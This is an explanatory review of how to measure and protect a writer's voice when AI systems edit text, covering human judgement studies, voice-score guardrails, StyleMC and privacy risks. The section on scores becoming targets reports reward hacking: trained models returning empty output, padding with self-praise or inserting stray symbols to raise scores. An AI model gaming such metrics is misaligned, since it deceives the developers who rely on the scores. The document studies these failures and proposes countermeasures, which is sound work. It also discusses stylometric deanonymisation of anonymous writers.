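|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9% | 76.1% |
| Fewer function words | 94.0% | 65.3% |
| Fewer function words and altered word order | 89.2% | 67.6% |

The students' accuracy fell about as much as the classifier's, or more, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. But they saw only two sentences with fewer function words and three with both changes, so those sentences may just have been hard. Księżniak treats the pilot only as a test of feasibility. The task also used imitations of famous authors, and people may recognise a colleague's emails by different habits.

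### How far readers agree about style

Human judgement is a useful standard only if people agree with one another. Jangra and colleagues gave three annotators 396 cases like those in their comparison of personalised and generic AI texts. None of the annotators was the author being imitated. A month later, they repeated the exercise on 129 cases.

| Question | Agreement | Agreement in the repeat |
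|---|---|---|
| Which text better covers the requested content? | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Which text better reflects the author's style? | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Which text would you use to write your own answer? | 0.400 | 0.385 |

The researchers call the last question "copy-editing preference", though it is about usefulness rather than correction. It had five possible answers, so people choosing at random would agree 20% of the time.

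Much of the 0.641 agreement on style could be due to chance. Besides choosing one text, annotators could answer that both matched the author's style, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell the difference. "Both" was the most common answer, and the three annotators chose one text over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases. Two people who each answered "both" at random 80% of the time would agree on it in about 64% of cases.

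When the annotators did choose, their choices had little to do with the automatic measures. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10 for ROUGE-L (a measure of shared word sequences), 0.08 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, 0.05 for StyleDistance and 0.005 for the Wegmann model. This doesn't prove that the measures are wrong, because the annotators made few clear choices and were comparing two texts by the same model. Annotators who don't know the author are therefore a weak standard for validating the measures.

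### What strangers infer about the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help changes the impression readers form of an author, which they do even when they can't recognise who it is. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and then as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people then read the paragraphs, with no mention of AI, and answered 29 questions about each text and its writer.

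| Readers' impression | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 points |
| Clear | +9.5 points |
| Confident | +7.8 points |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 points |
| Angry | −3.7 points |
| More educated | Odds 5.3 times as high |
| Higher income | Odds 4.4 times as high |
| Native speaker of English | Odds 4.1 times as high |

These figures leave out the 16% of cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers presumably wouldn't have used the AI's. The results were similar with those cases included.

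The changes were smaller when the model had the writer's whole paragraph, which is the case closest to editing. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated out of 100, the average change was 4.8 points when the model was told to "rewrite" the paragraph, 6.0 when it was told to "improve" it, and 10.5 when it had only the writer's numerical rating.

AI help also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded relatively unconfident gained 18.3 points for confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. AI help also made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with what the writers had reported about themselves. This suggests that the larger gains did not simply correct the impression left by writers who were surer of their views than they sounded.

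Writers' average tolerance for AI making their writing clearer was 80.8 out of 100, but only 35.0 for AI making their politics seem more extreme. Even so, they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. Baumler's participants, who had to spend two minutes on each draft and who all edited at least one, probably edited more than people usually do.

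In a follow-up with 669 writers, warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which paragraph they preferred. So a lack of warning doesn't seem to be the only reason writers accept the AI's version. But the warnings were general and didn't point to particular phrases, so writers may still have missed the ones that changed how their opinions came across.

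Another follow-up tried to make the model add less extremity. Telling it to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. The researchers also generated several paragraphs and used a trained model to choose the one it predicted would come closest to the writer's apparent position, which cut the added extremity by 55%. But writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, seemingly in part because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident.

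The changed impressions may affect how readers behave. In a game with real money, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author. They gave 1.56p more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p for the paragraphs where AI had changed impressions most and 0.58p where it had changed them least. The researchers picked these groups by the size of the change, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how well the original paragraphs were written.

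These readers were strangers who saw one paragraph by each writer, so the study measured their impressions of the writer, not whether they could recognise the writer's voice. An editor could remove all of someone's semicolons without affecting any of the 29 answers. Stance affects both impressions and recognition, since a rewrite that removes "honestly" and "perhaps" changes how confident the writer seems and how recognisable they are.

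### How to run a blind check

A better human check is to ask the author and people who know the author's writing. *Panza* (2024), a study of an email assistant trained on its user's own messages, shows why the test must include genuine texts. Acquaintances of five authors read a mixture of real and generated emails and marked the ones they thought a bot had probably written.

| Emails | Marked as suspicious |
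|---|---|
| Genuine | 6 of 25 |
| Panza, trained on most of the author's emails | 7 of 25 |
| Panza, trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 |
| Llama 3 8B without this training | 16 of 25 |

The acquaintances were almost as suspicious of the author's own emails as of the assistant's, probably because they knew that some of the emails came from a computer. Without the genuine emails for comparison, the 7 messages out of 25 that they found suspicious would have looked like a failing of the assistant.

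In another of the study's tests, authors and people who knew them matched generated emails to one assistant trained on each of two authors, one trained on a stranger, and an untrained model. They identified the two authors' assistants about 64% of the time. Participants usually recognised the other two sources, so the main difficulty was telling the two authors apart. Guessing between two would give 50%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. Even people who know a writer well may recognise their style only some of the time.

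A check on an AI editor could go like this:

1. Choose at least 20 texts that the author wrote alone some months ago, and have the AI edit them.
2. Fix the clear errors in the originals, and make the apostrophes and formatting the same in both versions, so that these don't give the answer away.
3. Show the author both versions of each text in random order and ask which sounds more like them. Then ask which they would rather send.
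4. Show each acquaintance only one version of each text, and ask whether it sounds like the author.
5. Include some versions by a human editor who had the same instructions as the AI.
6. Keep the answers hidden until everyone has finished.

The two questions in step 3 help separate voice from quality. The author may remember some of the originals, so older texts are better. Choosing between unlabelled versions is an established method. For example, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers trained in creative writing compare human and AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors in blind pairs.

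Acquaintances should see only one version because comparing two would show them what the editor had changed. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) offers a compromise, in which readers rated three passages by one writer separately, in random order, before seeing all three side by side and guessing which ones involved AI. Asking about AI last matters because knowing that AI was involved affects people's judgement. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar describes a study of more than 1,300 people in which those who knew that a message was AI-generated judged it more harshly.

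The human-edited versions help separate the AI's effect from the effect of the instructions, as they do with similarity scores. Feedback during the test would teach people to spot AI prose, as it did the Czech participants, but the test is meant to measure whether they recognise the author.

Small tests can detect only large effects. An author with no real preference will still pick the same kind of version at least 15 times out of 20 in about 4% of tests, so a result of 14 to 6 is weak evidence. If the author would choose the original 60% of the time, a test needs about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Asking several acquaintances produces more answers, but adding texts helps more than adding readers because answers about the same text aren't independent.

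Researchers can use the same answers to test the similarity score by checking whether the version the author chose in each pair also scored higher. Where it did not, a measure based on counts can show which writing habits were responsible.

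## Using a voice measure as a guardrail in an editing tool

An editing tool can automatically compare each edit with its draft before the writer sees the result. This check acts as a guardrail when it blocks, flags or redoes an edit whose score crosses a threshold. The scores are too noisy to determine whether one short email still sounds like its author, so the design has to allow for false alarms and missed damage to the author's voice.

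### From reference sample to decision

A workable design has six steps:

1. Store a reference sample of the writer's unassisted texts, sorted by kind, and work out the normal range for each kind.
2. Save the writer's draft before the AI changes anything.
3. Ask the model for the lightest edit that does the job, and tell it to keep the writer's voice.
4. Score the draft and the edit against the reference sample, and record the shift between them.
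5. Check separately that the edit fixed the errors and kept the meaning.
6. Accept the edit, flag it, try again, or offer the writer smaller edits.

The instruction in step 3 helps but can't replace the check, since van Nuenen found that it removed only about a third of the average change in style.

Step 5 is separate because an edited sentence can sound like the writer and still reverse their argument. Embeddings can miss such a reversal, so a tool could also show the writer every number, name, negative and hedge that differs between the two versions.

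The decision in step 6 could follow rules like these:

| Voice score | Meaning | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift | Same | Shows the edit as usual |
| Large drop | Same | Tries once more, then offers smaller edits |
| Any | Possibly changed | Points out the changed claim and waits for the writer |
| Too little text to score | Same | Lists the changed habits without a verdict |

The rota message falls in the last row. At eighteen words, it is far too short to score, but the tool can still flag that the professional rewrite dropped "honestly" and replaced "that's on us".

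For the retry, the tool should give the model a description of what went wrong. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that a tool could adapt. A language model reads four of a person's texts and fills in a profile covering 28 aspects of style, with supporting quotations and habits to avoid. It writes a draft, revises it against the profile, and scores the revision from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as syntax and tone. It then revises again to improve on the lowest-scoring criteria, leaving alone those that scored 4 or 5.

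The results overlapped more with what the person actually wrote than a standard method's did in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. An LLM judge's style scores rose by only 0.21 on a five-point scale. The experiment generated new texts rather than editing drafts, so the evidence is indirect. It still suggests that a tool should keep the real samples, because writing from the profile alone gave worse results in all 27 comparisons.

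Repeated retries weaken the check. Suppose the editor damages the voice on every attempt, each damaged edit has a 20% chance of passing, and the attempts' scores are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With a single retry, which makes two attempts, it is 36%. This is why the table lists smaller edits as the next step after one retry.

### How many alarms would be right

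Suppose a tool checks 1,000 edits, of which 100 damage the writer's voice, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. The number of damaged edits it catches depends on how well the measure tells writers apart. For Sawant's bloggers, a threshold that rejected 5% of the author's own texts also rejected about 26% of other people's single posts and 80% of their groups of five. If a damaged edit scores like another person's text, the tool would catch about 26 of the 100 damaged edits when scoring texts singly and 80 when scoring them in groups of five.

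| | Catches 26% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged edits caught | 26 | 80 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| All alarms | 71 | 125 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 37% | 64% |
| Damaged edits missed | 74 | 20 |

In general, if *p* is the share of edits that damage the voice, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

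A better editor therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 edits damaged the voice, just 25% of the alarms would be correct, even with the check that catches 80% of damaging edits.

The 80% figure applies only to batches of five edited texts, where four harmless edits could hide a bad one. For a single email, 26% is more realistic.

The assumption that a damaged edit scores like a stranger's text can be wrong in either direction. The model-generated posts in Sawant's study scored well below other bloggers' posts, so a complete rewrite may be easier to catch than the table implies. An edit that keeps most of the draft will usually score higher than a stranger's text and be harder to catch.

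These figures also come from judging a text on its own. Measuring the shift from the draft could do much better, because an unusual topic or occasion affects both versions. Let σ be the spread of scores for single texts, and ρ the correlation between the scores of drafts and harmless edits of them. The spread of the shift is then:

$$\sigma_{\text{shift}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For single posts, the gap between an author and a stranger was about one σ. If damage lowers the score by that much, harmless edits leave it unchanged on average, and the shifts follow a normal curve, a check with 5% false alarms catches this share:

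$$\text{share caught}=\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}-1.645\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is still 26%. At 0.9, it is 72%, and 62% of the alarms are correct. A high correlation is plausible when the edits are light, but developers would have to measure it on their own users' texts.

### Warn, filter, rank or train

A tool can use the same score in four places.

| Place | What the tool does | Main weakness |
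|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the writer what changed | The writer may ignore it |
| Filter | Rejects an edit beyond the threshold | It has nothing better to offer |
| Ranking | Generates several edits and picks the best-scoring one | The winner may have fixed the least |
| Training reward | Adjusts the model so that its edits score higher | The model may learn to exploit the score |

A warning leaves the decision with the writer, but the general warnings that Röttger and colleagues tested made no reliable difference. A warning that names the missing word or phrase might do better because the writer can act on it immediately.

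A filter is suited to gross failures, such as a one-line message that comes back as three paragraphs. With ordinary edits, false alarms from a filter do more harm than those from a warning, because the filter discards a good edit before the writer sees it.

Ranking reduced distortion in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, but it also cut the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Readers who saw a writer as extreme also tended to see that writer as confident and clear, so choosing the less extreme paragraph reduced all three. The more closely a quality was associated with perceived extremity, the more the ranking reduced it. Ranking by voice could similarly lose some of the improvement from editing if the candidate closest to the writer's old emails is also the one that leaves their clumsiest sentences unchanged.

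### Steering with StyleMC

A tool can also use the score while the text is taking shape. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, built StyleMC, which makes many small changes to a text and tends to keep those that bring it closer to a chosen author's style embedding. It assigns each version *x* a probability that depends on the author's sample *y*:

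$$p(x\mid y)\propto e^{-\sum_i\alpha_iE_i(x,y)}$$

Each *E* is a penalty, and each *α* sets how much that penalty matters. When StyleMC revises an existing text, it applies four:

- how improbable the text is under a language model adapted to the author
- how far its style embedding is from the author's
- how much its meaning differs from the original's
- how many words differ from the original's

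In each round, StyleMC hides two words or pieces of words, and a second language model fills the gap. StyleMC accepts a change that lowers the total penalty and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It runs 80 rounds for every word or piece of a word in the text, so a text of 200 pieces takes 16,000 rounds. It then returns the version with the lowest penalty.

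Khan and colleagues used it to rewrite Reddit comments in the style of users from other communities, with 16 sample comments from each target user. They measured style with a version of LUAR and with the Wegmann model. Higher values are better in the first three numeric columns.

| Version | LUAR | Wegmann model | Same meaning | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 0.660 | 0.435 | | |
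| GPT-4 rewrite | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 62.6 |
| StyleMC | 0.768 | 0.618 | 0.968 | 14.7 |
| StyleMC without the meaning penalty | 0.831 | 0.680 | 0.501 | 47.7 |

StyleMC kept far more of the meaning than GPT-4 did and changed far less text. Without the meaning penalty, both style scores rose, but the similarity of meaning fell by almost half. A tool that ranked versions by style score alone would have ranked the one without the penalty higher.

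Which system scored higher also depended on the style measure. StyleMC beat GPT-4 on LUAR, the type of model used to steer it, but lost on the Wegmann model, which had no role in steering it. In a second test, in which the systems wrote new text in an author's style, StyleMC came closer to the author's own writing on LUAR (0.849 against 0.852) than on the Wegmann model (0.762 against 0.864). It closed 96% of the gap between GPT-4 and the author's writing on LUAR, and 55% on the Wegmann model. Some of the improvement carried over to the independent measure, so StyleMC did more than raise its LUAR score, but LUAR alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

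One of the paper's successful examples is close to caricature. StyleMC rewrote a comment about global warming for an Australian user and added "Ahhh, bloody heck", though neither expression appears in the three sample comments printed beside it.

To protect a writer's voice, a tool would start from the AI's edit and revise it toward the writer's own embedding. Khan and colleagues did not test that use, and the comments in their study averaged only 68 words.

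### Edits that writers can accept one at a time

Writers need fewer tools to judge a smaller edit, because they can see all of it. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest separate edits to arguments that were rude, overheated or unclear. Each edit replaces one passage and has to make sense even if the writer rejects all the others. For example, an edit that changes "Me and Dana was" to "Dana and I was" would fail, because it leaves the verb uncorrected.

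During training, an edit had to pass three checks to count as human-like:

- **Meaning:** the sentence stays about as similar to the original as in 99% of human edits.
- **Fluency:** the edit doesn't make the grammar worse.
- **Pattern:** the sequence of kept, added, deleted and replaced words resembles the sequences that human editors produce.

The total reward combined the share of edits that passed with a score for how appropriate the whole argument had become:

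$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{argument}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{edit}}$$

After training, 67% of the model's edits passed all three checks, compared with 54% before training and 23% for an earlier system that rewrote whole arguments. Human raters saw much less improvement. On a five-point scale for how human-like the edits were, the model scored 4.46 after training and 4.42 before. The checks had also served as the training reward, so the trained model's pass rate probably overstates the quality of its edits.

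Lighter editing also fixed fewer arguments. After one round of the trained model's edits, 42% of the arguments were classified as appropriate. A version rewarded only for appropriateness reached 90%, but just 32% of its edits passed the three checks.

None of these checks measures voice, and one sentence is too short for a style score. A tool could score the whole text with all the suggestions accepted, then undo one suggestion at a time, keeping the others, and score the text again. Ten suggestions would need 11 scores. If restoring "honestly" raises the score more than undoing any other edit, the tool can suggest rejecting that edit first. Small differences between embedding scores may be noise, so counts of the writer's habits are a better basis for explaining the choice to the writer.

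### Complete rewrites and slow drift

A wholesale rewrite changes so many writing habits at once that almost any measure will detect it. In the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, GPT-5 mini changed the mix of words nearly three times as much as the students' own revisions did. A check that rarely flagged the students' revisions would have flagged most of the model's.

Slow drift is harder to catch because each edit looks harmless. Suppose a tool flags any edit that lowers the similarity score by at least 0.05, and a writer presses "polish" ten times, lowering the score by 0.02 each time. The tool flags none of these edits, although the score has fallen by 0.20 in total, which is more than the gap between an author and a stranger for Sawant's groups of five posts.

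Ziegenbein and colleagues observed this kind of drift in meaning when they fed their model's output back to it for 11 rounds. The share of edits that passed the meaning check fell by only 0.068, but the similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.243, from 0.742. Raters who compared four versions for overall quality still ranked the 11th-round version first for 82% of arguments. Readers judging quality may therefore prefer a text that is further from what its author wrote.

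To fix this, the tool can compare each version with the draft saved in step 2 as well as with the version just before it. In the "polish" example, the total drop reaches 0.06 after the third press, and the tool raises an alarm. If the writer adds a paragraph by hand, the tool should add it to the saved draft too, or it will count the writer's own work as drift.

Drift can build up across documents if the tool adds accepted edits to the reference sample, so it should add only text the author wrote without AI help. The tool can also average the shifts in voice over many edits to detect losses too small to see in one. If the average loss is a fifth of the standard deviation of the shifts, it can't be reliably detected in one email, but over 100 emails it is twice the standard error.

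### When the score becomes the target

An editing tool trained to raise a voice score will also learn to exploit the score's errors. The simplest way to score well is to return the draft unchanged, but the tool could also leave typing errors in or add some. Proofreading can lower the score, as it did for one participant in the study by Baumler and colleagues.

Some of these failures have occurred in training. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, trained a model to rewrite Reddit posts in other people's styles. The first reward added LUAR similarity to the target author, *T*, and dissimilarity from the original author, *A*. In early experiments, this sometimes produced models that returned nothing or only a few words. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for changing the length:

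$$R=T+A-(LP^{\alpha}-1),\qquad LP=e^{\,1-\frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}}$$

If the rewrite is as long as the original, *LP* is 1, which means no penalty. With this penalty included, training raised the share of rewrites that were closer to the target author than to the original author from 32% to between 44% and 48%. Similarity of meaning fell slightly, from 0.754 to about 0.73, because the reward didn't account for it. A rival prompting method reached 59%, but it sometimes copied irrelevant content from the target author's examples. LUAR was used for both the reward and the style test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would have shown up on another measure.

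Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, relied even more on one judge. They trained models to write stories in the style of four novelists, and a style judge supplied 60% of the reward. The same judge then gave the Jane Austen model an average score of 0.984, against 0.521 for a much larger model without this training. A score of 1 marks a level of similarity that only a quarter of genuine same-author pairs exceed. The Austen model's score might mean that it imitates her very well or that it learned to exploit the judge, and the study has no second measure of style to show which. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may still reward matching words and topics, and that their small set of plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings.

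Training on scores for general writing quality has caused other problems. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a conventional reward model added about seven times as much needless explanation and praise of its own work as one trained with the paper's method. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story-writing model trained directly on another model's verification scores repeated phrases more often than before training and inserted strings of stray symbols. Neither study rewarded similarity to a particular person's writing, but a model could probably exploit a voice score just as easily.

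The most useful remedy is a second, different kind of style measure that the editor never trains on or ranks by. Pairing LUAR with function-word counts works better than pairing two versions of LUAR, which would miss many of the same differences in style. The StyleMC results are good evidence for this remedy, since the second measure still showed a gap that had almost disappeared on the first. If the main score keeps rising after the second stops, the editor is probably exploiting flaws in the main score.

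A tool also needs to keep some of the writer's texts hidden from the editor. If the editor has seen 15 old emails, its edits may become more similar to them because it copied phrases. Similarity to five emails it hasn't seen is harder to raise by copying. A separate count of remaining errors would show whether the editor has stopped correcting.

Another option is to keep updating the judge. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for completing the task with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the system's output from human examples as training proceeds. This makes any one trick less useful, because the discriminator can learn to detect it. In three domains, the method matched human style better and reduced reward hacking without losing accuracy on the task. However, training is harder to keep stable, and the features available to the discriminator strongly influence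 which parts of the style the system learns.

Human spot checks should include edits that passed, since reviewing only flagged edits won't show what the check misses. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 passed edits would contain about eight damaged ones if the check catches 26% of the damage, and about two if it catches 80%. The reviewer should be the writer or someone who knows their writing, and should see the original draft. Ziegenbein and colleagues' raters showed that people asked about quality may prefer a text that has drifted from the original.

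### Being held to an old style

A reference sample can only describe how someone used to write. Patel, Kini and colleagues built profiles from people's earlier texts and compared them with the same people's later texts. The profiles predicted many habits, including a reviewer's exact sign-off. But one researcher wrote "we propose" although the profile listed the first person as something to avoid, and the reviewer left out the fractional star rating that the profile had identified as a trademark. A guardrail that enforced those profiles would have overridden the writers' own choices.

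The measure should score only the changes the AI editor made, not the writer's own. Writers also need to be able to exclude from the measure a habit they want to lose, choose which years of their writing count, and turn the check off for a text that is meant to sound different.

### Unequal errors

Second-language writers may get more false alarms because their drafts often contain more errors. Suppose each correction lowers the voice score by 0.005 and the tool flags a drop of 0.05. A writer whose draft needs four corrections sees a drop of 0.02 and no alarm, but one whose draft needs 15 sees a drop of 0.075 and gets an alarm, even if both wanted only proofreading. Comparing the edited text with a draft in which only the errors were fixed would remove much of this difference.

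That comparison is a problem for dialect writers because somebody has to decide what counts as an error. "Me and Dana was" is normal grammar in some varieties of English. Khan and colleagues point out that people who write in a dialect may want suggestions that keep it, so a tool should ask before treating dialect features as mistakes. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that editing for "appropriateness" can turn into policing the tone of groups whose ways of arguing differ from the standard.

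The closest evidence on unequal errors comes from authorship attribution. In *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) tested whether a classifier made more mistakes with Reddit users of a particular gender, native language or generation. They found no such difference when the true author was among the candidates. When they removed the true author, the classifier tended to choose someone from the same group as that author, although the strength of this tendency varied with the group and the number of candidates.

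This makes the choice of comparison texts important for a guardrail. If a Hindi speaker's different-author level is calculated from texts by native English speakers, it will probably be too low, and an edit that sounds like any other Hindi speaker could pass. The study doesn't show how fair a guardrail would be, because it didn't test edits and most of its non-native writers had very good English.

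Adding an AI-text detector to a tool's voice check may introduce another bias. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews studies in which detectors mislabelled English learners' writing as machine-written more often than native speakers' writing. It suggests that some of the difference may come from formal register and rigid templates, which any writer can use. Developers should measure false-alarm rates separately for each group and kind of writing, since a 5% average could combine 3% for one group with 15% for another.

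### A profile that can identify its owner

A good voice profile can also reveal who wrote an anonymous text. Wyss and Overdorf give the example of an employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint about the company. With about 5,000 words from each of 16 Reddit users, their classifier picked the right person roughly 70% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An employer whose writing tool stored a profile of each employee would already have the necessary samples. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that combines style measurements with an LLM's reasoning to identify who wrote news articles, and can also advise the writers on safer wording.

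Deleting names from the profile doesn't solve the problem. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets by 250 people, using either each person's real history or an anonymised version. LLM judges preferred the paraphrase to the person's own tweet about half the time when it was based on the real history, but only 13% of the time when it was based on the anonymised one. The paraphrases kept the original meaning in about 95% of cases. Anonymising removed family details and cultural references as well as slang, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it suggests that a profile without identifying details is much less useful for sounding like someone.

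A style embedding is safer to store than old emails in one respect, because nobody can simply read it. But it is designed to match a person's writing, and StyleMC uses such an embedding as its target, so a thief could in principle use a stolen one to imitate its owner without seeing the emails. StyleMC can also hide an author. In a test that matched texts by 180 Reddit users, it raised the equal error rate (the point where the false-match and missed-match rates are the same) from 11.6% to 36.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

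*Who Owns the Text?* describes a lighter alternative, in which an assistant extracts five descriptions, such as tone and sentence structure, from a short sample. These would reveal less if they leaked and can guide an editor, but they don't give a guardrail enough to score. Liu, Agarwal and May recommend keeping all personal data on the user's device to prevent malicious imitation, and they permit their method only on public datasets or with the target author's explicit consent. Writers should also be able to delete their profiles, and an employer that pays for the tool shouldn't be able to read them.

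### Tools that people can use

At least one public tool already does part of this. *SETEC Voiceprint*, by the developer anotherpanacea-eng, documents an add-on for AI assistants that compares a draft with a baseline of the writer's own work. The add-on reports the distance between them as a version of Burrows's Delta, along with the features that contribute most to it and a private list of phrases that revision should leave alone.

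The documentation warns that a large distance can come from a change of register, the passage of time or a real change of voice, and that the tool can't distinguish between these causes. It describes some of the tool's statistics as noisy below 200 words and meaningless below 50, and tells users not to apply the usual interpretation to second-language writing. The tool also includes programs for testing its error rates on labelled texts. All this shows what the tool calculates and how its developer intends people to use it, but it isn't evidence that writers who use the tool keep more of their voice.

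A vendor that says its commercial assistant writes "in your voice" may only be putting a few adjectives or old emails in the prompt. To support a stronger claim, the vendor would have to publish its voice measure, the comparison texts, the false-alarm rate and the share of voice-damaging edits it catches, along with results from a separate measure not used to build the product.
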